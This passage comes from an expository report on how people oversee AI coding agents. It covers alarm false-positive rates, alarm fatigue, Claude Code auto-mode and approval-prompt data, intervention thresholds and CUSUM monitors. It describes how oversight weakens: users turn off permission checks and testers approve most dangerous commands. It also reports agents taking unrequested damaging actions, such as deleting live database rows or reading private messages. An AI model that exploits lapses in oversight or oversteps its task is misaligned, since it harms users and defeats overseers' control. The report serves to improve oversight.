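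In this example, waiting can help even if her timing isn't perfect. If she gives the command a second early or late, the robot settles after about 28 seconds, half the time it takes when she acts at once. But if she waits 20 seconds, the robot overshoots to 7.5 and takes about 66 seconds in total. And if the new goal were at −5, the robot would move further from it with every second she waited. The proof shows that waiting sometimes helps, not that operators should wait as a general rule. It also assumes that the operator knows how the system moves.

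People can learn some of this timing from experience. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, asked people to redirect a swarm of robots from one formation to another and compared when they intervened with the calculated best time. People learned to approximate the best time, and they could do better when displays showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on. The task suited learning because it had a correct answer that the researchers could calculate.

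### Noise, drift and delay in AI agents

Agents built on language models have features that resemble noise, drift and delay, but none of the agent experiments described so far fitted Deming's model to them. The parallels below are therefore inferences, except where a study measured the feature itself.

Noise is the best supported, since the best action often changed when Liu and colleagues repeated their branching experiment at the same decision points. The funnel result applies most directly when a correction outlasts the error that prompted it, as a change to an agent's standing instructions does. Suppose an agent asks too few questions on one task, so its manager tells it to ask more. On the next task it asks too many, and she tells it to ask fewer. If both results were mostly due to chance, she is changing instructions that were already about right, which is like moving a funnel that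 was already well aimed. If she instead fixes one file in one run, the fix may not affect later runs, in which case the doubling of variance would not apply. The damage that critics did by rolling back steps within a run needs a different explanation.

A company can estimate the noise by running the same tasks several times without changing anything. Suppose it tests an agent each week on 50 tasks, and the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. The agent will complete 40 on average, but in about 19% of weeks it will complete 37 or fewer by chance. A manager who rewrites the instructions after each of those weeks will make changes that the evidence does not support, and she will probably credit them with the recovery that usually follows.

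Drift may occur because the supplier updates the model, the company's code changes, or the user's goal changes from one hour to the next. It can also occur within a run if one mistake leads to others, as in Yan and colleagues' model. An early correction then helps more than one would expect from the funnel experiment. A company could look for slower drift by repeating a fixed set of tasks over several months and checking whether the average result changes by more than chance would explain.

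The database migration is a clear example of delay. The developer tells the agent to keep the old function names, and the agent needs ten steps to update every file that uses them. After three steps the tests still fail, so she tells it to use the new names instead. Some files now follow the first instruction and others the second, and the next test failures are partly due to her own corrections. She would do better to decide, when she gives the first instruction, how many steps the agent needs before the tests can show whether it worked.

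Liu and colleagues' experiment with handing back control comes closest to testing whether waiting helps an agent, but it changed the number of overrides as well as the time between them. A better test would vary only the time between corrections and keep their number and content the same.

Even if agents do need time, the comparison with swarms is imperfect. Walker and colleagues' robots followed a rule that pulled connected neighbours towards agreement, so the operator could reasonably expect the swarm to settle. A language-model agent may not settle on a correct answer. The agents that Duan and colleagues studied corrected about half of their errors without help, so waiting is reasonable for only some of them.

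The predictive display may transfer better than the advice to wait. Before starting a migration, a coding agent could list the tests it expects to break and the step at which each should pass again. The developer could then compare the failures with this list. She would have little reason to step in when a listed test failed before that step, but a test that was still failing afterward, or was never listed, would be better evidence of a fault. This would work only if the agent's forecasts were reasonably accurate, which a company could check on past migrations before relying on them.

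## Alarms, approval prompts and the overseer's attention

An overseer who can't watch every step of an agent's work needs a way to know when to look. Alarms flag suspicious actions, and approval prompts make the agent wait for her answer. But dangerous actions are usually rare, so most of the actions they bring to her attention are harmless.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are dangerous. An alarm catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it flags 4.5 dangerous actions and about 50 safe ones, so only 8% of its 54 alarms are real. In general,

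share of alarms that are real = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·f)

where π is the share of actions that are dangerous, s is the share of those that the alarm catches, and f is the share of safe actions that it flags. When π is small, f matters much more than s. If the alarm caught all five dangerous actions, 9% of its alarms would be real. If it instead flagged 0.5% of safe actions rather than 5%, nearly half would be.

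Even the original alarm is informative. A flagged action is about 17 times as likely to be dangerous as an average one, and only about one in 1,900 unflagged actions is dangerous. But the overseer can easily respond to it badly. If she blocks every flagged action, she stops 50 sound actions to prevent four or five dangerous ones. A task of 20 sound actions has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm, so she would needlessly block something in most tasks. She may instead learn from experience to ignore the alarm, because dismissing it is right 92% of the time, but then all five dangerous actions will go ahead. She can avoid both mistakes by examining each flagged action before deciding, provided she examines the fiftieth as carefully as the first.

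Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a working system. In auto mode, a model, instead of the user, approves or blocks the coding agent's riskier actions. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check then re-evaluates those.

| | Safe actions wrongly flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Share of flags that are real if 5 in 1,000 actions are dangerous |
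|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in the example | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 5% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 51% |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is imprecise, since it comes from only 52 real cases. The last column depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, only 2% of blocks would stop a dangerous action, even with both stages. False blocks do less damage here than they might elsewhere, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

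### The cry-wolf effect

People who hear many false alarms may respond to later alarms more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers reasonably want to miss as few emergencies as possible, so they make alarms respond to the slightest deviation. Most alarms then turn out to be false, and people come to trust them less.

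The experimental evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reviews simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision warnings prone to false alarms. Other simulator studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one of the paper's own experiments, participants ignored the warning sounds whether their reliability was high or low. One earlier study found a benefit from false alarms, because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

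Alarms in laboratory studies can also be right far more often than alarms for rare events. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for mines with an automated detector, and half the trials contained a mine. The version of the detector that raised more false alarms flagged 90% of the mines and 24% of the empty scenes, so 79% of its alarms were real. If only five scenes in 1,000 had contained a mine, under 2% of its alarms would have been real. Hospitals provide better evidence of how people behave when most alarms need no response.

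### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

*Alarm fatigue* is a loss of responsiveness caused by too many alarms. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that intensive-care nurses respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and that 86% to 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors are false. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms.

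*Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites very different figures of 15.3% for false alarms and 70.8% for valid ones. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differing definitions of a false alarm. If a patient's oxygen dips and recovers within seconds, the alarm is valid because the dip was real, but nobody needed to do anything. An overseer needs to know how often an alarm requires action, so the higher false-alarm figures are more relevant to her.

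Nurses leave many alarms uninvestigated. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. It found that 58% of responses were ineffective, because nurses silenced the alarm, responded late, ignored it or switched it off without finding the cause. A training manual reduced ineffective responses from 61% to 53%.

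Many of these responses may have done no harm, since most alarms need no action, but nurses may treat a real emergency the same way. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the US Food and Drug Administration have both attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. It is less clear how far the number of alarms would have to fall before nurses paid more attention. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has established exactly how the number of alarms relates to fatigue, and that there is no agreed way to measure fatigue.

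Eric Brandwine, a vice-president of security at Amazon, expects the same decline in people who repeatedly approve agents' actions. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he says they do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but loses that discipline after weeks of false alarms.

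### What Claude Code users approve

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for most Claude Code subscribers and published data comparing it with human approval (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In that data, users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading.

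The approval rate is weak evidence by itself. If 99.5% of actions were safe, as in the example above, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the prompts. The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that users push back on some requests. However, a user may reject a plan because she would prefer a different approach, so the two rates aren't comparable measures of vigilance. The settings that users choose are clearer evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. At some point, 62% of users have turned off permission checks altogether or told the program to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off.

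To test vigilance directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
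|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little to auto mode. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode stopped alone.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue from the session also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the early dangerous commands, although some may already have been in the habit of approving prompts in their own work.

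The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they were not working on their own projects, had no files or customers to protect, and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could instead have made them more careful. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own code. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when customers let agents run for longer, so an independent replication would be valuable.

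The company's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026. A model rated harm from 0 to 10 in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review. A rating of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Actions rated 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

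Nobody randomly assigned these users to manual approval or auto mode. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. Users who follow this advice will use manual approval where mistakes do the most damage, which would raise its rate even if both modes caught the same share of mistakes. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous attempt, those sessions would count as harmless and lower auto mode's rate. The direction of the result agrees with the controlled study, but the size of the difference is weak evidence of how much harm auto mode prevents.

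The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode protects against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. In an earlier engineering post, Anthropic itself called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

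### Whether fewer or clearer prompts would help

People catch more dangerous actions when they expect them. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. Players also blocked many harmless commands. For example, 45% refused to let the agent delete old build files, a routine step. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

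If too many prompts wear people down, sending fewer should help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this with a guard program that scores 125 proposed actions and refers the riskier ones to a reviewer. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. Her chance of catching one then drops by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the guard refers every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. Referring only the riskiest 64% lowers that to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then go through without review.

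The simulation assumes that the reviewer tires, so it can't show that real people do. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later. Keeping reviewers like them fresh would therefore raise the share they catch by about 12 percentage points at most.

An independent experiment found no sign that fewer prompts make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group was prompted about every action and approved 40% of those seven. For another group, a model automatically allowed eight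 harmless actions, so participants were prompted only about the other ten, most of which they should have refused. Yet this group approved 46% of the seven actions that went beyond the user's request.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. Participants chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed most decisions. When the assistant later asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time. This figure is harder to compare with the others because participants' rules determined which prompts they saw, and because Yan recruited some of the group after random assignment had ended.

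The experiment is a weak test of fatigue, since 18 prompts in a couple of minutes may be too few to tire anyone. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. A user who never asked for travel insurance might still want it, so approving the purchase is less clearly a mistake than approving a command that wipes a disk.

People may also approve dangerous actions because the prompt doesn't show what will happen. The command that fooled the most players in Wauters's game was "npm run analyze", which 65% approved. It looks like a routine request to run one of the project's scripts, but this script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script's contents in a log just above the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically,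 often because the user had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) links approval prompts to earlier research on app permission screens, which found that few users paid attention to the screens or understood them. Agents' actions can be harder to judge because the information needed may lie outside the action. This may partly explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans and so few single actions. A plan states what the agent intends to do, while a prompt for a single command may leave the user to work that out.

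### What experienced users do instead

Experienced Claude Code users skip manual approval in more sessions than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic did not count approvals of individual actions, but it interprets the pattern to mean that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

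Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more human input, and the default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each action. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. A rise in interruptions therefore doesn't only reflect more caught mistakes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more cautiously, observing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even experienced users leave 91% of turns uninterrupted.

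Developers who watch an agent and interrupt when necessary may read its approval requests less closely, a hypothesis that Wu and colleagues suggest for future research. If so, at a company that requires approval for every action, the most experienced developers will scrutinize those actions less than the company would infer from its records. Anthropic argues against rules that require such approvals and says that what matters is whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. Its data show how experienced users supervise agents, but not whether their approach is safer.

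### Whether overseeing erodes the skills it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseers lose skill as well as getting tired. An overseer needs to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, but when an agent does the work for her, she loses the practice that keeps her knowledge fresh. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As a system handles more of the routine work, its operator becomes less able to take over in the rare cases it can't handle.

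The decline could also affect the agents. Developers often train models on human feedback and may count a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which are harder to scrutinise. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk rather than something researchers have observed.

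Much of their evidence on skills comes from people who use AI to write, learn or program, not from people who spend months supervising agents. *Looks Fine to Me*, in which 36 people checked a coding agent's work, is more directly relevant. Participants who rated themselves as advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowledge of the underlying work therefore seems to matter, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and it didn't test whether anyone had lost skill by using agents.

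That result also bears on an objection Mitchell and colleagues consider, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. If using agents taught people to supervise them, the more experienced participants should have caught more defects. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while its plan is still unfolding. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that an overseer must still have the attention and skill to use them. Explanations can also be wrong, or make people trust a system too much.

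Dhanorkar (2026) reports in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers tend to treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. Such shortcuts save time but miss defects that the tests don't cover. To discourage them, Mitchell and colleagues propose having the overseer record her own judgement before she sees the agent's recommendation, or asking her at high-stakes moments what evidence would change her mind. These steps take time, and some evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Using them for every prompt would add to the load that causes approval fatigue, so they make most sense for the few actions that could do serious damage.

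Other proposals would save the overseer's attention. An agent could work freely within set limits and present all its changes together when it finishes a unit of work. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks and share long watches among several people. They could also ensure that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from approving it. Overseers would regularly do the underlying task without AI to preserve their skill. The paper does not test any of these measures on people who oversee agents.

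An overseer who rarely intervenes may lose the ability to do it well. She can practise on tasks set aside for that purpose, rather than intervening more often and disrupting an agent that is working well.

Training may also help if it shows people what they missed. Halfway through the study in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants learned how their code had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since every participant received the feedback.

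Mitchell and colleagues also propose *canaries*, known errors that a company plants in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. Canaries would let a company repeat Anthropic's experiment on its own staff and projects, without running anything dangerous. They would also give the overseer more reason to examine each alarm. If a company added ten harmless test actions to the 1,000 in the opening example, and the alarm caught nine, the share of alarms that call for a refusal would rise from 8% to about 21%.

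Canaries might have to be frequent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so this is only a hint that the extra vigilance after an attention shock fades quickly. Canaries are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. If an employer used missed canaries to rate its staff, rather than to decide when they needed a break or more training, overseers would have a reason to refuse anything that might be a test, including sound work.

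## How to set an intervention threshold

The break-even failure rate, p*, rests on the assumptions that a failure and a spoiled success are equally bad and that intervening takes no time or effort. These are reasonable for a benchmark, where every task counts the same. At work, one failure may waste an hour and another may destroy a customer database, so an overseer needs a threshold that depends on what she could lose.

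### When failures and disruptions cost different amounts

Let L be the loss from a failure, G the loss from disrupting a success and c the cost of stepping in, all in the same unit, such as hours of work. If the overseer lets the agent continue, the expected loss is p·L. If she steps in, a share 1 − r of the failures still happen, she spoils a share d of the successes, and she pays c. The expected loss is then

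p·(1 − r)·L + (1 − p)·d·G + c

This is smaller than p·L when

p > (d·G + c) / (r·L + d·G)

When c is zero and L equals G, the right-hand side is p* again. The overseer in the earlier example rescues 60% of failures and spoils 10% of successes. If G = 1, c = 0.02 and L = 1, she should step in when the risk of failure exceeds about 17%. The threshold falls to 2% if L is 10 and to 0.2% if L is 100. She should therefore not step in over a 10% risk of a wasted hour, but she should over a 1% risk of a loss 100 times as large.

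The threshold also depends on how she intervenes. Blocking prevents every failure but also spoils every sound action, so r and d are both 1. When L is 100, blocking is better than not intervening only above a risk of about 1%, and better than correcting the agent only above about 2.2%.

Nobody can say exactly how bad losing a database would be. If L is between 50 and 200, the threshold is between 0.4% and 0.1%, which is still far below 17%. A rough estimate of L is therefore enough to sort actions into a few groups. Errors in r can matter more. If nothing the overseer does would rescue the run, r is 0 and the formula gives a threshold of 120%, which means she should never intervene.

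### When to check before acting

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the same kind of rule, which Pauker and Kassirer derived for doctors in 1975. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has a disease and H the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. A doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above

1 / (1 + B/H)

For an overseer, B = r·L − c and H = d·G + c. Substituting these gives the threshold above. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* illustrates how much the threshold can vary. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it kills quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy.

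In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer then asked when a doctor should test before deciding whether to treat. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that an imperfect test splits the treatment threshold in two. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, she should treat without testing, because a negative result would not reassure her enough to withhold treatment. Between the two, she should test and treat only if the result is positive.

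*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for both thresholds. For an overseer, let s be the share of failing runs that a check catches, f the share of sound runs that it wrongly flags, and t its cost. She should leave the agent alone below

(f·H + t) / (f·H + s·B)

and step in without checking above

((1 − f)·H − t) / ((1 − f)·H + (1 − s)·B)

The table uses the overseer from the earlier example and a check that catches 80% of failing runs, wrongly flags 10% of sound ones and costs 0.01.

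| Loss from a failure (L) | Threshold if she can't check | Leave the agent alone below | Step in without checking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 5% | 44% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.8% |

When the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes intervene without checking first, because the check misses a fifth of failures and each missed failure does great harm. The range in which checking is worthwhile narrows as the cost of a check rises. When L is 1, the range disappears once that cost exceeds about 0.07.

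An approval prompt is also a check, and its value depends on who answers it. Suppose an action has L = 100, a refusal would block it, and the reviewer refuses 3% of safe actions. If she also refuses 80% of dangerous ones, asking her is the best choice when the risk is between 0.05% and 4.7%. If she refuses only 17% of dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, that range narrows to 0.24% to 1.2%. At a risk of 2%, a company should therefore ask the reviewer if she refuses 80% of dangerous actions, but block the action without asking if she refuses only 17%.

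Doctors have not used the model much. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those doctors apply in practice. One reason they give is that people count the same outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the harm it does. A company could make this mistake with an agent. Suppose one unauthorised command in 100 destroys data worth 1,000, so the average loss per unauthorised command is 10. L should be 10 if the company estimates the risk of an unauthorised command, and 1,000 if it estimates the risk of destroyed data. If it combines the risk of destroyed data with an L of 10, its threshold will be about a hundred times too high.

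### Ignoring small deviations

Someone who repeatedly adjusts the same process also has to decide how large an error is worth correcting. In Deming's experiment, moving the funnel took no extra work. But a manager who rewrites an agent's standing instructions has to test them again, which takes about as much work for a small change as for a large one.

Del Castillo and Göb (2019), in *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*, describe a rule that Box and Jenkins found in 1963 for when to adjust a machine tool. They assumed that the process drifts, that the cost of a deviation from target grows with its square, and that every adjustment has the same fixed cost. Under these assumptions, the cheapest policy is a dead band. The operator forecasts the next deviation from a weighted average of past results, does nothing while the forecast stays within a limit on either side of the target,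 and corrects the whole forecast deviation once it passes the limit. Because the forecast averages many results, one bad result rarely triggers a correction.

If the process drifts slowly relative to the width of the band, the best limit is approximately

(6·C·v / a)^(1/4)

where C is the cost of an adjustment, v is the variance of the drift in one period, and a is the cost of an error of one unit for one period. Suppose a customer-support agent should pass 10% of its conversations to a person, and this rate drifts by about one percentage point a week. An error of one point costs $50 a week, an error of two points costs $200, and retuning the agent costs $675. The limit is the fourth root of 81, or three points. The manager should leave the agent alone while the forecast is between 7% and 13%, and she will retune it about every nine weeks. If retuning cost 16 times as much, the limit would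 only double, but she would retune about a quarter as often.

Del Castillo and Göb also review later extensions, in which a policy like a dead band remains optimal when adjustments are free but the operator makes mistakes in carrying them out. This case is closer to an intervention that can spoil good work. The limits should also widen towards the end of a production run, since a correction has less time to be useful. An overseer could likewise tolerate larger deviations late in a run, unless the effects of those deviations will last beyond it.

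These mathematical results apply to an agent only if its errors behave as the model assumes. A dead band suits errors that start small and grow, such as a slowly rising rate of unnecessary questions, but not errors like deleting a database, where there is no small error to ignore.

### Acting on accumulated evidence

A manager may also need to know whether an agent has changed at all. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small signs of change until together they are strong enough to act on. To watch for an increase in failures, she calculates

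S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

where x_t is the number of failures in week t, μ is the normal number, and k is an allowance for chance. She investigates when the sum exceeds a limit, h.

Suppose an agent attempts 50 test tasks a week and normally fails 10, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The manager sets k at half a standard deviation, or 1.4, and h at five standard deviations, or 14.1. Just before week 5, the supplier updates the model.

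| Week | Failures | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 12 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 14 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 11 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 16 | 12.6 |
| 11 | 14 | 15.2 |

The sum passes the limit in week 11. A manager who looked at each week separately and waited for a result three standard deviations above normal (19 failures) would not yet have noticed the change. A manager who reacted to any week with 13 or more failures would have caught it immediately, but would also have reacted to about one normal week in five.

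A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a quality-control textbook, gives averages for a CUSUM chart with these settings that detects changes in both directions. With a limit of five standard deviations, the chart raises a false alarm every 465 readings and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10. Lowering the limit to four standard deviations shortens the delay to about eight readings but produces a false alarm every 168. Waiting instead for a single reading beyond three standard deviations produces a false alarm every 370 readings and takes 44 readings to detect the same shift. This single-reading rule is slightly faster for very large shifts, so factories often use both methods.

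The best allowance is half the size of the shift the manager most wants to detect, according to *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026). After a correction, she can also start the sum at half the limit instead of zero, so that she finds out sooner if the correction didn't work, without having to keep control of the system herself. In the textbook's figures, this cuts the average delay from about 10 readings to 6 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

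Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested CUSUM alarms within individual runs. The monitor learned from healthy runs what an agent's next step usually looks like, then added up the departures from that pattern. Compared with a simpler monitor that scored each step separately, its detection rate was nine percentage points higher for faults that began within three steps of the end of a run, and 40 points higher for those with at least nine steps left. In another group's collection of agent failures, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, which leaves little time to accumulate evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports that a detector that accumulated evidence flagged the start of a fabricated passage after 11 to 13 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 31 for one that scored each token alone.

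When Dubey tuned the monitor on one model and used it on another, it raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that prompts, tools and user feedback can change as well as the model, and any of these changes could make an old limit wrong.

A score that accumulates also has to be able to fall. Modgil built a monitor that scored an agent's "frustration" and other negative states and called for an intervention when a score passed a fixed level. In five coding runs, its triggers fired on between 39% and 83% of actions. Modgil first attributed this to the agents showing no sign of recovering from difficulty, but later published a correction explaining that none of the monitor's rules could lower the score and that the decay meant to reduce it over time never ran. A CUSUM avoids this problem by subtracting the allowance at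 every step.

When a task allows simple checks, they may work better than statistical alarms. Dubey wrote checks that recalculated an agent's stated total from the data it had received and tested whether it had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of 63 sound runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of the sound runs. On 120 new tasks, the checks caught 93% of failures and again flagged no sound runs.

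Dubey then rolled each flagged run back to its last fact-gathering step and told the agent which check had failed. This recovered 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for a rollback and a plain retry, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%. Giving the agent details of the error, which often included the correct total, worked no better. No sound run was harmed because none triggered a rollback, whereas Vasudev and colleagues' critic often interrupted sound runs. The approach requires tasks whose results a program can verify, and a retry did not help when the tool was broken.

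### Sorting actions by how easily they can be undone

An overseer can't estimate L for every command, but she can sort commands into groups. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends three tiers. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own. They keep an operator informed when they take medium-risk actions, and they need a person's approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. An automated filter removes clear policy violations before they reach the reviewer. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default.

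The severity-weighted threshold depends heavily on whether an action can be reversed. If the overseer can undo an action in a minute, L is about a minute's work, however alarming the action looks. Companies can therefore raise the threshold by making actions reversible. If an agent moves old records to an archive instead of deleting them, L may fall from 100 to 1, which would raise the threshold from 0.2% to 17%.

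AWS offers no data on whether tiers improve results. Claude Code's auto mode is a partial test of tiers, since it targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It succeeded in blocking dangerous commands, which supports the automated filter, but Anthropic did not test whether tiers work better than scrutinizing every action equally. Tiers will save time, but Ting Yan's experiment found no sign that fewer prompts make reviewers more careful.

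Reviewers can look at reversible changes in batches. Suppose each review costs a developer five minutes of lost concentration, apart from the time spent reading. Two per cent of the agent's changes are mistakes, and every later change in the batch that builds on a mistake takes two minutes to redo. If she reviews n changes at a time, the cost per change is

5/n + 0.02 × 2 × (n − 1)/2

which is lowest when n is about 16. If 10% of changes were mistakes, the best batch would be about seven. This assumes that she reads the sixteenth change as carefully as the first. No experiment described so far has compared batches with individual prompts.

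### Intervening more at the start

A new agent is more likely to fail than an established one, so it seems natural to intervene often at first and less as it improves. The evidence for this approach comes mostly from robot training. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people corrected robots that were learning tasks such as inserting a memory module into a computer. The interventions became rarer and shorter, and the robots reached a 100% success rate on nearly all the tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours. But the interventions became rarer largely because the robots improved, so the study doesn't show that tapering caused the robots' success.

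*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives a more explicit schedule. The operator guides the robot through its first three to five attempts, then lets it explore until time runs out, even after it goes badly wrong. If the robot fails five times in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. The paper argues that in such situations exploration within safety limits often works better than frequent guidance. It also notes that operators can't follow the schedule strictly, and treats it as a guideline.

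Other systems reduce human intervention automatically. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a robot that learns when a person would probably step in and asks for help less often as its actions become more like the person's. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions and an 8.6% higher success rate than earlier methods. However, a model took over most of the corrections, so people had less to do but the robot may have needed just as much correction.

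Early interventions are worth more in training because the robot learns from them. If correcting a failing action also teaches the agent something worth v, the threshold becomes

(d·G + c) / (r·L + v + d·G)

With L = 1 and the other values as before, a v of 1 lowers the threshold from 17% to 7%. As the agent runs out of things to learn, v falls and the threshold rises again. A coding agent in ordinary use may learn nothing lasting from a correction unless the developer adds it to the agent's instructions. The better reason to supervise a new coding agent closely is that she doesn't yet know how often it fails. To find out, she needs to check its work more often, but she doesn't need to correct it more often.

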